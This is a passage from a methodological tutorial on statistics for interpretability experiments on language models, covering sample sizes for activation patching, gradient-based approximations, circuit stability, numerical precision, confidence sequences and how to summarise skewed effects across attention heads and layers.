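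$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = 2.80 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 7.84\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

The ratio $\sigma/|\mu|$ is the coefficient of variation. Because the rule squares it, measuring an effect half as large with the same standard deviation takes four times as many inputs.

In the example, the effect is 0.02 nats and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the coefficient of variation is 10 and the experiment needs about 784 prompts. Without pairing, it would need about 39,200 for each version of the model. Using 784 prompts is enough to detect the effect but not to measure it precisely, because an estimate of 0.02 nats would have a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.034.

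The number of prompts needed can differ greatly within one experiment. By this rule, five prompts would be enough for Huang's five strongest heads, whose effects had a standard deviation of about 0.31 nats, although the normal approximation is unreliable with so few prompts. A head with an effect of 0.029 nats, the average for random heads, would need about 900 prompts if its effects varied as much.

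The standard error, not the standard deviation across inputs, shows whether an average effect is distinguishable from zero. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, ran models on factual questions with a wrong answer attached, then replaced the residual stream at one layer with its value from a run with the right answer. In Mistral 7B, on questions where a superficial cue favours the wrong answer, this restored an average of 0.32 of the right answer's logit, with a standard deviation of 0.96 across questions. Marín concludes that, given the standard deviation, the result does not support a localised site. But when the standard deviation is three times the mean, about 71 questions are enough to detect the effect, and the dataset has 182 of this kind. If all of them went into the average, its standard error is about 0.07, which puts the effect more than four standard errors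 from zero. Marín also notes that the effect does not persist across neighbouring layers, which is a better reason to doubt that one layer is responsible.

### Exaggerated sizes and wrong signs

Experiments with too few inputs miss most small effects and mismeasure the ones they find. The following table shows what to expect for the effect of 0.02 nats with a standard deviation of 0.2, assuming the averages are normally distributed.

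| Prompts | Standard error (nats) | Power | Average size of a significant result (nats) | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.040 | 8% | 0.096 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 17% | 0.050 | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.010 | 52% | 0.028 | under 0.01% |
| 784 | 0.007 | 80% | 0.023 | almost none |

With 100 prompts, an average has to exceed 0.039 nats to be significant. That is almost twice the true effect, so any significant result in the right direction overstates it. Reporting every estimate, significant or not, would remove the exaggeration, but 16% of the averages would still have the wrong sign with 100 prompts, and 31% with 25.

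The exaggeration can carry over into the next experiment. Suppose a pilot with 100 prompts gives a significant effect of 0.05 nats, and the experimenter uses that figure to plan a replication. The rule gives 125 prompts. If the true effect is 0.02, the replication has about a 20% chance of detecting it, and its failure will look like evidence against the pilot. It is safer to take only the standard deviation from the pilot and to use the smallest effect that would matter as $\mu$.

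When an experiment covers hundreds of components, correcting for many tests raises the threshold above 1.96, so the experiment needs more inputs. Picking out the largest measured effects also exaggerates them further. Later sections deal with both problems.

### Exact effects and gradient estimates

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effects of connections between components vary in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such connections. They used exact patching on two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and completing a range of years. By their count, this method takes two runs of the model per connection and input, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean, a coefficient of variation of around 0.5.

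This variation is mild when estimating an average, though they regard it as a fundamental instability. With 100 inputs, the standard error would be 5% of the effect. The variation causes more trouble when a researcher ranks connections and keeps only those above a cutoff. If two connections have true effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and their measured effects vary independently with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, then 100 inputs will rank them in the wrong order 7% of the time. With a coefficient of 1.5, this rises to 31%. There are usually many such pairs near a cutoff.

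Because exact patching is so expensive, most searches for important connections use gradients instead. In edge attribution patching, the experimenter

1. runs the donor prompt and saves what every component adds to the residual stream;
2. runs the original prompt and saves the same things;
3. makes one backward pass through the model, which gives the gradient of the output measure with respect to the input of every component, in other words how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly;
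4. multiplies, for each connection, the gradient at the receiving component by the difference between what the sending component added in the two runs.

In the notation used earlier, this replaces the exact effect with the first term of a Taylor expansion:

$$Y\big(x, A_c(x)\big) - Y\big(x, A_c(d)\big) \approx \nabla Y \cdot \big(A_c(x) - A_c(d)\big)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass per input are enough to approximate the effects of all the connections. But the approximation assumes that as an activation moves from its original value to the donor's, the output keeps changing at the same rate as at the original value.

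Suppose the model chooses between two words, and replacing a component's activation always reduces the correct word's logit lead over the other by 4.

| Prompt | Lead before | Lead after | Exact effect (nats) | Gradient estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | −3 | 2.74 | 1.08 |

On prompt A, the model is almost certain before the replacement, so a slight change in the lead has hardly any effect on the log-probability. The gradient estimate extends that nearly flat slope over the whole distance, which makes it about a ninth of the exact effect. On prompt B, the estimate is more than a third of the exact effect. As a result, the estimates for the two prompts differ by a factor of 15, while the exact effects differ by a factor of 4.

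Méloux and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The gradient estimates generally had a lower mean and standard deviation than the exact effects, but a higher coefficient of variation, often above 1.

Errors of this kind are most damaging for small effects, because collecting more inputs does not average them out. An error of 0.05 nats makes little difference to a head with an effect of 0.4, but it can change the sign of an effect of 0.02. The approximation is still accurate for effects that are small because the donor's activation barely differs from the original, since the error shrinks roughly with the square of that difference and the effect only in proportion to it. It is least reliable when an activation changes a lot but the output changes little, for instance because helpful and harmful consequences cancel. The additional variance also adds the most inputs when effects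 are small. Doubling a coefficient of variation of 0.5 raises the number of inputs required by the sample size rule from 2 to 8, while doubling one of 10 raises it from 784 to 3,136.

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and the donor. On prompt A, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.67, correct to two decimal places. Averaging only the gradients at the two ends gives 1.04, about 55% too high. A reasonable compromise is to use gradients to list candidates and then measure their effects exactly by patching, but the list may omit components whose effects the gradient underestimates, as it does on prompt A.

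### How much the selected connections change

A circuit is a set of connections that researchers select as responsible for a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues tested how stable circuits are by resampling each dataset 100 times with replacement and using integrated gradients to search for a circuit again each time. They compared every pair of resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. Two circuits of 25 connections each with that much overlap would share about 18.

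Individual results varied widely around the average. Every resample gave the same circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but the index was only 0.33 for ranges of years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The average index rose to 0.790 when they used newly generated datasets instead of resamples. They take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. That may be true, but two bootstrap resamples should differ from each other about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size from the same source, so a gap this wide suggests that the datasets also differed in size or in how they were made.

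Another experiment varied the resampling, intervention, estimation method and selection rule on a task involving ranges of years in GPT-2 small. Of the 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. Nearly every method therefore finds the same few connections, while the selection of the other 457 depends on the details of the analysis. Any small real contributions are likely to be among those 457, along with the false positives.

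### Inputs that are not independent

The formula $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ requires independent inputs, and many datasets contain several versions of each question. If there are $k$ questions with $m$ versions each, and the effects on two versions of the same question have correlation $r$, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\big[1 + (m-1)\,r\big]$$

With 100 questions, five versions of each and a correlation of 0.8, the factor in brackets is 4.2. The 500 inputs are therefore equivalent to about 119 independent ones, and treating them all as independent gives a standard error less than half as large as it should be. Writing more versions of each question hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would only raise the equivalent to 125.

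Resampling whole questions in the bootstrap, as Aamir and Bin Adil did, accounts for this. Mazaheri used up to five prompts per passage and resampled by passage.

Resampling questions doesn't account for choices that stay fixed throughout the experiment, such as the wording. In an earlier study, Aamir and Bin Adil used a single sentence for each type of objection. The odds that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave up a correct answer differed by a factor of 4 between emotional and plain objections. When they repeated the comparison with five wordings of each type, the difference disappeared, with the effect going in one direction on 30 questions and in the other on 35. The earlier result was specific to the original sentences. Paraphrases add little precision, but they show whether a result depends on the wording.

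### Reassigning the donors

Researchers typically draw the donors for a patching experiment once, at random, and keep them. Mazaheri tested how much this matters using 140 prompts about tracking objects as they swap places. Mazaheri patched 42 components, including the 24 heads of layer 39, and ran the experiment four times with the same model and task, giving the prompts new donors each time.

After correction for multiple testing, the four runs had 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components. Only 14 were significant in all four runs, and another 12 were significant in some. Ten of those 12 were individual heads in layer 39, with tiny effects of 0.001 to 0.005 in percentile rank. Log rank gave similarly varied results, with 23, 18, 16 and 22 significant components and 13 in common, so the saturation of percentile rank does not explain the variation. The effects of whole layers and whole attention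 blocks were stable across runs.

Two heads in layer 39 illustrate the difference:

| Component | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 39 | 0.0382 | 0.0346 | 0.0377 | 0.0505 | 4 of 4 |
| Head H15 | 0.0090 | 0.0079 | 0.0058 | 0.0094 | 4 of 4 |
| Head H17 | 0.0028 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 | 0.0036 | 2 of 4 |

H15 has about a fifth of the effect of the whole residual stream, yet it passes the test in all four runs, while H17 passes in only two. H17's estimates vary less than H15's in absolute terms, but they are so small that ordinary variation moves them across the threshold. All four of H17's estimates are positive, which is only weak evidence for a real effect because the runs used the same prompts. A researcher with only one set of donors would have reported H17 as a finding or as a null result, depending on which set they drew.

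Mazaheri treats the four runs as separate experiments and trusts what survives all of them. This is a strict standard. A component with 80% power in each run would pass four independent tests only 41% of the time, and although runs with the same prompts are not independent, some real effects will fail. If the estimand is an average over prompts and donors, it makes more sense to give each prompt several donors and average the results. With $n$ prompts and $k$ donors for each, drawn independently, the variance is

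$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_x^2 + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_d^2$ the variance between donors for the same prompt. If the two are equal, going from one donor to four reduces the total variance by 37.5%. The remainder comes from the prompts, so only more prompts can reduce it. The results for one prompt with its different donors also have to stay together in the bootstrap.

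### Rounding and software differences

Rounding in a model's calculations can matter when the effect being measured is small. People usually run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, where a logit might well lie, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, about three times the size of a 0.02 effect. In the 32-bit format float32, neighbouring values in the same range are about a millionth apart.

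Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model in three number formats and had another language model grade its answers. The verdicts on the bfloat16 answers agreed with those on the float32 answers only 88.4% of the time, and the verdicts on answers in float16, another 16-bit format, agreed 89.6% of the time. Changing only the number format therefore changed roughly one verdict in ten. When two words are nearly tied, a rounding error can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

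Their main causal result was a drop of 4.8 percentage points in how often Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer, so they ran everything in float32. When a different number format changes one verdict in ten, the rate itself can move by less than ten points, because changes in opposite directions cancel. But the changes add noise, and if the baseline and the ablated model ran in different formats, any imbalance between the two directions would look like an effect of the ablation.

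Rounding also affects graded measures. Mazaheri rescaled a model's internal activations in a way that should leave its output unchanged. In float32, no logit changed by more than 0.000014. In bfloat16, the same check showed a drift of about 3%.

Different software can have the same effect as different formats. Aamir and Bin Adil used a fast program for ordinary answers and a slower one that allows interventions. With identical weights, Llama-3.1-8B got stuck repeating itself in 13% of conversations on the slower program and in under 1% on the fast one. They therefore generated both sides of every causal comparison with the slower program, where repetition was equally common with and without the ablation. A simple test for this kind of error is to patch a component with its own activation from the same prompt. The effect should be zero, so any measured effect is numerical noise.

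### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers often check a result after 100 inputs, run another 100 if it is not yet clear, and stop once an ordinary 95% confidence interval excludes zero. This invalidates the interval, because its 5% chance of missing the true value applies only to a single sample size fixed in advance. Each further check adds another chance of stopping because of random variation. If the true effect is zero, ten evenly spaced checks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19%.

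Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends confidence sequences for this situation. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with at least 95% probability. Researchers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

The simplest construction starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent scores between 0 and 1, however they are distributed. For a sample size fixed in advance and an error probability of $\delta$, it gives an interval of

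$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

To allow for repeated checks of the results, Asiaee divides the error probability among all possible sample sizes, giving $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ to size $n$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so the probability that any interval is wrong is at most $\delta$. At 2,000 inputs, this widens a 95% interval from ±0.030 to ±0.070.

Such an interval is far too wide for most small effects, largely because it ignores how much the scores vary. Betting sequences take this variation into account. For each candidate value $m$ of the true mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The interval at any moment consists of the values of $m$ for which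 the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 units quickly for wrong values of $m$, so the interval narrows quickly.

Asiaee tried both the Hoeffding and betting sequences on GPT-2 small, restoring sets of 3 to 13 heads in a corrupted run of the name-completion task. All the sets recovered an estimated 96–97% of the behaviour. Establishing that the 13 heads recover at least 90% took 1,875 prompts with the Hoeffding sequence and 102 with the betting sequence. The measured difference between two compressed versions of a small image classifier was 0.033. The betting interval of ±0.016 excluded zero, but the Hoeffding interval of ±0.067 included it.

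In a separate test on the image classifier, Asiaee checked the interval after every 10 inputs and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions, both kinds of sequence contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed.

These methods need scores with known limits, which log-probabilities and logit differences don't have. Asiaee's solution for patching is to divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs and clip the result to between 0 and 1, so any negative value becomes 0. This is a mistake for small effects. If a component restores 0.2 of the behaviour on half the prompts and removes 0.2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, but the clipped average is 0.1. A statistically valid confidence sequence would then show that the clipped average is positive. Limits on both sides of zero, such as −1 and 1, avoid this problem but make the interval somewhat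 wider.

Confidence sequences are most useful when each run takes a lot of compute and stopping early would save many runs. Otherwise, it is simpler to estimate the standard deviation from a pilot, calculate the number of inputs needed, run them all and analyse the result once. The ordinary confidence interval is then valid, and it is narrower than a confidence sequence at that sample size.

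## Skewed effect sizes across heads and layers

Most experiments cover dozens or hundreds of components, and readers mostly see summaries, such as the effect of a typical head, how layers compare, or the top ten heads' share of the total effect. If a few effects are many times larger than the rest, different summaries of the same measurements can support opposite conclusions, even when the experimenter has used enough inputs to measure each component's average effect precisely.

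### What published distributions look like

The heads in Huang's random sets of five had an average effect of 0.029 nats each, which estimates the average over all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The 144 effects therefore add up to about 4.2 nats. The five strongest heads average 0.412 nats each and make up about half of that total, or 2.1 nats. The other 139 average about 0.015 nats each.

Some of those 139 heads work against copying. One in twenty random sets averaged −0.033 nats or lower, which is possible only if at least one head in the set is at −0.033 or below. Each head appears in only 3.5% of the sets, so there are almost certainly at least two such heads. The smaller effects also vary by layer. Heads that Huang drew from the same layers as the top five, excluding those five, averaged 0.051 nats.

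*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports a similar distribution of scores in six models, with a few heads scoring large positive values, the great majority near zero, and a negative tail. The scores do not measure the effect of ablation. A head gets a negative score if its contribution to the right answer comes mainly from outside the passage that contains the answer. Ablating up to 50 of the most negative heads affected neither retrieval from the text nor recall from memory, so a negative tail in a score does not necessarily mean that any head is harmful.

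Not every distribution has one or two dominant heads. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) zeroed heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. The following table shows the five heads selected for arithmetic in Qwen and for questions about digits (such as whether a number is odd or prime) in Llama.

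| Rank | Qwen, arithmetic (nats) | Llama, digits (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.095 |

The top head accounts for 67% of the sum of the five effects in Qwen and 28% in Llama. The ranks don't quite follow effect size because Quirke ranked heads by how much more their removal hurt the target task than any other task. On arithmetic in Mistral, the third-ranked head has an effect of 0.877 nats, ten times that of any other on the list, but removing it hurt another task almost as much.

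Some behaviours have no large single effects. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models so that a behaviour would depend on fewer connections, then removed the remaining connections one at a time. Every removal lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 in circuits of at most eight connections, but none did in the largest circuit for completing docstrings (descriptions of functions in code). In matched circuits from the frozen models, the median share of connections that met this threshold was zero. Accuracy can hide moderate effects, so these connections may differ more than this measure shows.

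### Three different distributions

A "distribution of effects" can mean any of three things:

- the effects of one component across inputs, $e_c(x,d)$ for a fixed $c$;
- the true average effects of all the components, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_C$;
- the estimated average effects of all the components, $\bar{e}_1, \dots, \bar{e}_C$.

The standard error is computed from the effects across inputs, which can also be skewed. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (not the copying study discussed earlier), gave Pythia models four labelled examples of a hidden rule and asked for the label of a fifth case. In one setting, removing 11 heads together lowered the correct label's average lead over the wrong one by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. The ablation must have corrected many narrowly wrong answers while reducing the lead by larger amounts on prompts where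 the model's choice did not change. The 11 heads therefore appear helpful when judged by the average lead alone but harmful when judged by accuracy alone.

The true averages are what people usually have in mind when they say that a few heads do most of the work. Nobody observes them directly. A bar chart of measured head effects shows the estimates, which spread out more than the true effects because each includes sampling error. If the errors are independent between components,

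$$\text{variance of the estimates} \approx \tau^2 + \overline{s^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects and $\overline{s^2}$ is the average squared standard error. Experimenters normally test all heads on the same prompts, so some of the error is common to all of them. That part moves the whole chart up or down without widening it.

### A layer with 24 heads

Suppose a layer has 24 heads, and their true effects are 0.40 nats for one head, 0.03 for another and 0.01 for each of the other 22. The mean is 0.65/24, or about 0.027, and the median is 0.01. The standard deviation across heads is

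$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40^2 + 0.03^2 + 22 \times 0.01^2}{24} - 0.027^2} \approx 0.078$$

Researchers often look for unusual heads using the z-score, a head's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The 0.03 head has a z-score of (0.030 − 0.027)/0.078, or about 0.04, so it looks ordinary. But if each head's measurement has a standard error of 0.004, the 0.03 head is 7.5 standard errors from zero and 5 standard errors above the median head.

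The z-score fails here because the one large head produces nearly all of the standard deviation. For the same reason, it doesn't show how extreme the large head is. Among 24 values, no z-score can exceed $\sqrt{23}$, or 4.80, when the standard deviation is computed as above. The head with an effect of 0.40 nats has a z-score of 4.79, and raising its effect to 4 nats would increase the z-score only to 4.80. Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation rule would set the upper threshold for this layer at 0.18 nats, so a head with an effect of 0.15 nats, fifteen times that of a typical head, would not count.

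Now suppose the experimenter has far fewer prompts. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats across prompts, a standard error of 0.004 requires 2,500 prompts, while 25 prompts give a standard error of 0.04. With 25 prompts, about nine of the 22 small heads would get negative estimates, though none has a negative true effect. The highest of the 22 estimates would typically be around 0.09, well above the true effect of the 0.03 head. The chart would show the usual published pattern of one large effect and many near zero of both signs, and sampling error would explain nearly all of it except the large effect.

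One check is to measure all the heads again on separate prompts and correlate the two sets of estimates. If every head has the same standard error $s$ and the errors are independent, the expected correlation is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

With 25 prompts in each set, this gives a correlation of 0.79 for the example. Without the head whose effect is 0.40, the correlation is 0.01. A high correlation can therefore come from a single head and provide no evidence about the others.

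A rank correlation is harder to inflate in this way because it gives each head the same weight. Across all 144 heads, Huang found a rank correlation of 0.974 between the estimates from the two halves of the prompts. This would be very unlikely if the estimates for the weaker heads were mostly noise, so their standard errors must be well below the top five's average of 0.03 nats. Most of the small effects of zeroing a head are evidently reproducible, but they could reflect either a contribution to copying or just the disruption from the zeros.

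### Choosing a summary

We can see what different summaries measure by comparing the layer described above, layer A, with a layer B whose 24 heads each have an effect of 0.027 nats.

| Summary | Layer A | Layer B | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.027 | 0.027 | What is the total effect per head? |
| Median | 0.010 | 0.027 | What does a typical head do? |
| Mean without the top two and bottom two heads | 0.010 | 0.027 | What do heads do on average, apart from the extremes? |
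| Largest | 0.40 | 0.027 | How strong is the strongest head? |
| Chance that a random head beats one from the other layer | 8% | 92% | Which layer's heads tend to rank higher? |
| Largest head's share of the total | 62% | 4% | How concentrated are the effects? |

The two layers have the same mean effect. Layer B is stronger when they are compared by median, trimmed mean or ranks, and layer A is far stronger when they are compared by their largest head effect. These comparisons are all correct, but they measure different properties of the layers.

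The median is a poor summary of a layer's effect when the outlier is the head the experimenter is looking for, because outliers don't affect it. Layer A's median would be 0.01 whether its strongest head had an effect of 0.04 or 4. The trimmed mean has the same problem because removing two heads from each end discards both heads that differ from the rest. People often recommend the median for skewed data, which is good advice when the outliers are errors. Here, the median is useful for describing the background against which a head stands out, and it can support the claim that most heads in a layer do little, but not the claim that the layer as a whole does little.

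Ranks discard the size of the differences, which can be a drawback or an advantage. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The ordinary correlation was 0.983, but the rank correlation was only 0.60. The two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, and their top 150 by 91%. So the gradient estimates are good enough for finding the strongest heads, which was the experimenters' purpose. But about 97% of the heads are outside the top 150, and the rank correlation mostly reflects how well the methods agree on the order of those, so the 0.60 matters to anyone studying small contributions.

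A short list of the largest heads can leave out much of the summed effect. In layer A, the 22 small heads together make up 34% of the total, although none makes up more than 2%. However, a share of the summed effects is not a share of the behaviour. The single-head effects of Huang's top five add up to 2.1 nats, while the whole behaviour amounts to only about 0.56 nats if a model without copying would guess among the four words in the list. Either several of these heads are necessary for the same thing, so the sum counts it repeatedly, or zeroing them does more than remove copying. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows directly that intervening on two heads of GPT-2 small can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the two single effects.

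Shares based on direct logit attribution also omit indirect effects. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the later half of a model's layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, while removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29%.

When there is room for a chart, a quantile plot avoids having to pick a single number. The experimenter sorts the estimates and plots each against the value that a standard normal distribution would have at that position. In layer A, the standard error is 0.004 and the 22 small heads differ only by sampling error. Their points therefore form a roughly straight line with a slope of 0.004 that ends at about 0.018. The 0.03 head is above this line, but the gap is too small to see on an axis that runs up to 0.40, so the plot needs a second panel without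 the largest head.

### One layer against three others

In Mazaheri's experiments, information about a passage's language reaches the end of the prompt around layer 39, so Mazaheri tested whether heads in that layer also attend to the passage more when the question requires knowing the language. The test compared 24 heads in layer 39 with 72 in layers 15, 27 and 51, on 200 passages. It measured shifts in attention without patching anything, so the results are not causal effects, but they show how much a comparison of layers can depend on the choice of summary statistic.

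| Layer 39 | The other three layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Largest head | Median head | 4.5 |
| Median head | Median head | 1.90 |
| Largest head | Largest head | 1.16 |

The ratio of 4.5 is weaker evidence that layer 39 is special than it appears. When Mazaheri shuffled the layer labels among the 96 heads, so that "layer 39" became a random set of 24, the ratio was still 3.46. The largest of 24 numbers will normally be well above the median of the numbers it came from, so 4.5 should be compared with 3.46 and not with 1.

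Comparing the largest value in layer 39 with the largest in the other layers is fairer, but it is biased in the opposite direction because the other layers have 72 heads and layer 39 has 24. If heads were assigned to layers at random, the largest of all 96 values would be in layer 39 a quarter of the time, so a ratio above 1 is unremarkable. The ratio of the medians should be about 1 under random assignment, which makes 1.90 the most informative of the three ratios. Mazaheri reports it as the main result and gives no p-value for any of the three.

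It would be easy to compute an impressive p-value by treating the 96 heads as independent observations. But heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose the shift of head $h$ in layer $l$ is $m + a_l + b_{lh}$, where $a_l$ is common to the whole layer and $b_{lh}$ is particular to the head. Averages over $H$ heads then vary from layer to layer with variance

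$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{H}$$

Measuring more heads shrinks only $\sigma_b^2/H$. Even with unlimited heads, layers would still differ, and one would have the largest effect. Whether layer 39 stands out depends on how much layers ordinarily differ, which we can learn only by measuring other layers. Shuffling individual heads across layers doesn't help, because it breaks up any resemblance among heads in the same layer and so makes any real layer look unusual.

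If nothing distinguishes four layers, one chosen in advance has a 25% chance of ranking first. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 20 layers. Mazaheri's model has 64 layers, but only every fourth one has standard attention heads, so even a complete survey would cover 16 layers and reduce the chance to 6%. Assuming that layer averages follow a normal distribution allows stronger conclusions, but with only three others for comparison, a layer has to be about 5 of their standard deviations from their mean to be significant at the 5% level. With 15 others, 2.2 standard deviations are enough.

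The narrower claim that the median head in layer 39 shifts more than the median head in layer 15, in this model and on prompts of this kind, requires data from only those two layers. Every head in both layers has been measured, so the only uncertainty comes from the prompts. Data from many layers is needed to conclude that layer 39 is exceptional, or that layers which gather information behave differently from layers which don't. The second conclusion also requires data from more than one layer that gathers information.

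Testing each head separately wouldn't have settled whether layer 39 differed from the comparison layers. After correction for multiple tests, 94 of the 96 heads shifted significantly. In layer 39, 23 of the 24 heads shifted towards the passage, compared with 21 in layer 27 and 20 in layer 51. When Mazaheri used only the last token of the prompt instead of the last nine, one of the comparison layers came out ahead of layer 39.

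How one averages over inputs can decide a comparison of layers as well. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, disrupted the first or last third of a model's layers by moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average. They then measured the loss of accuracy on solutions to maths problems and on Wikipedia text, scoring the model on the token three positions beyond the text it had seen. Their statistic is the additional damage to maths from disrupting the early layers, minus the same quantity for the late layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was +0.025 overall, which would suggest that early layers matter more for maths. Broken down by the type of token to be predicted, it looks very different:

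| Token type | Early minus late |
|---|---|
| Whitespace | +0.518 |
| Content words | −0.008 |
| Numbers | −0.018 |
| Function words | −0.026 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 |

Whitespace makes up only 8.1% of the tokens to be predicted in the maths solutions and 2.5% in the Wikipedia text, but removing it changes the overall statistic from positive to −0.025. Disrupting the late layers made the three models studied in detail predict a single space at 70–91% of positions in the maths text, which raised their accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. Disrupting the late layers therefore appeared to help, and the early layers looked important by comparison, for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. The overall result was positive in all five models tested, so replication alone would not have exposed the problem.

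### Effects that cancel

Individual effects can cancel, so their mean and total can be close to zero even when none of them is. In the experiments with hidden rules, Wang divided heads into writers, which support the correct label, and cancellers, which work against it. In Pythia-410M, on one of the two families of rules, the eight writers had a joint effect of 0.25 nats and the six cancellers −0.29. Removing all 14 heads together had an effect of 0.00, which alone would suggest that they do nothing, but removing only the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. The signs also depend on the task. One group that opposed the correct answer on a rule task supported it when the task was to name antonyms.

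Opposing heads can be in the same layer. When Mazaheri patched single heads of layer 39 on the language task, head 15 had an effect of 0.0194 in percentile rank and head 16 an effect of −0.0421. Two other heads were at 0.0099 and 0.0093. These four average to almost exactly zero, while patching the layer's entire attention output had an effect of 0.0193. Neither the average nor the block's effect gives any hint that the strongest head in the layer works in the opposite direction. (This comparison used 60 prompts and one set of donors.)

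Cancellation is a particular risk for searches that start with whole layers. *HydraHead* (2026) patches all the heads in a layer together, then tests individual heads only in the layers that pass this first screen. In those layers, a drop of 0.01 is enough to mark a head as critical. Screening by layer saves a lot of computation, but if a layer contains one head with an effect of 0.05 and another with an effect of −0.05, and the effects are additive, they will cancel and the layer will be discarded before its heads are tested.

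Noise inflates absolute values, so adding them up is an imperfect remedy. When the true effect is zero and the standard error is $s$, the absolute value of the estimate averages about $0.8s$. In the 24-head example with a standard error of 0.04, the absolute estimates for the 22 small heads would add up to about 0.72 nats, although their true effects add up to 0.22. The largest head's share of the total would fall from 62% to about 34%, purely because of the small sample. It is better to report the positive and negative sums separately, and to use one set of prompts to assign heads to each sum and another to measure them. Wang did this by assigning the roles first and then measuring the groups on 500 held-out prompts.

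Interactions between heads, as well as cancellation, can make the sum of their individual effects smaller than their joint effect. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compared the sum of the single-head effects in one model's first layer with the sum of their absolute values and the effect of removing the heads together. Even the absolute sum, 0.462, was too small to account for the joint effect, so opposite signs could not explain the gap and the heads' effects must depend on one another.

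### Layers with different numbers of components

Total and maximum effects both tend to grow with the number of components, which matters whenever an experiment compares heads with neurons or layers of different kinds. Yan and colleagues count 1,200 heads and 76,800 neurons in GPT-2 XL. If heads and neurons had the same average effect, the neurons' total would be 64 times as large. If none of them had any effect, noise alone would typically put the largest estimate about 3.3 standard errors above zero for the heads and about 4.3 for the neurons.

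The count depends on how components are defined. Yan and colleagues count neurons at the output of the MLP, where there is one for each entry of the residual stream, which gives 4,608 for DistilGPT2. Most researchers count the units inside the MLP, which would give four times as many. *Through the Looking Glass* tested how such a choice affects a summary of the same model and computations. It compared treating each of the 64 channels in a head's output as a separate component with treating each head as one component. Counting by heads cut the number of components needed to reach 90% of the total credit by more than half and raised the apparent share of attention by two thirds.

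Medians and other quantiles don't grow with the number of components, so they are a reasonable way to compare typical members of groups of different sizes. To compare maxima, one can repeatedly draw 24 heads from the larger group and average the maxima across draws. For a question about a whole layer, it is simplest to intervene on the whole layer, and sometimes this is the only option. Layer 48 in Mazaheri's model uses a form of attention that can't be divided into heads, so a ranking of heads would omit it. Yet on the object-tracking task, patching layer 48's whole attention output had a larger effect than patching layer 39's for two of the four sets of donors.

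## Testing hundreds of components at once

After measuring every head in a model, an experimenter must decide which of the hundreds of average effects to believe. A statistical test can help, but it needs a null hypothesis, and researchers use two quite different ones.

Under the zero null, the component's average effect is exactly zero, $\mu_c = 0$. Under the comparison null, its effect is no different from those of comparable components (its controls), such as the other heads in its layer, whatever those effects are. Testing the zero null means comparing the estimate with its standard error, so more prompts make the test more sensitive. The test of the comparison null uses the component's rank among its controls. More prompts help only until that ranking is clear, after which the number of controls limits the test's sensitivity.

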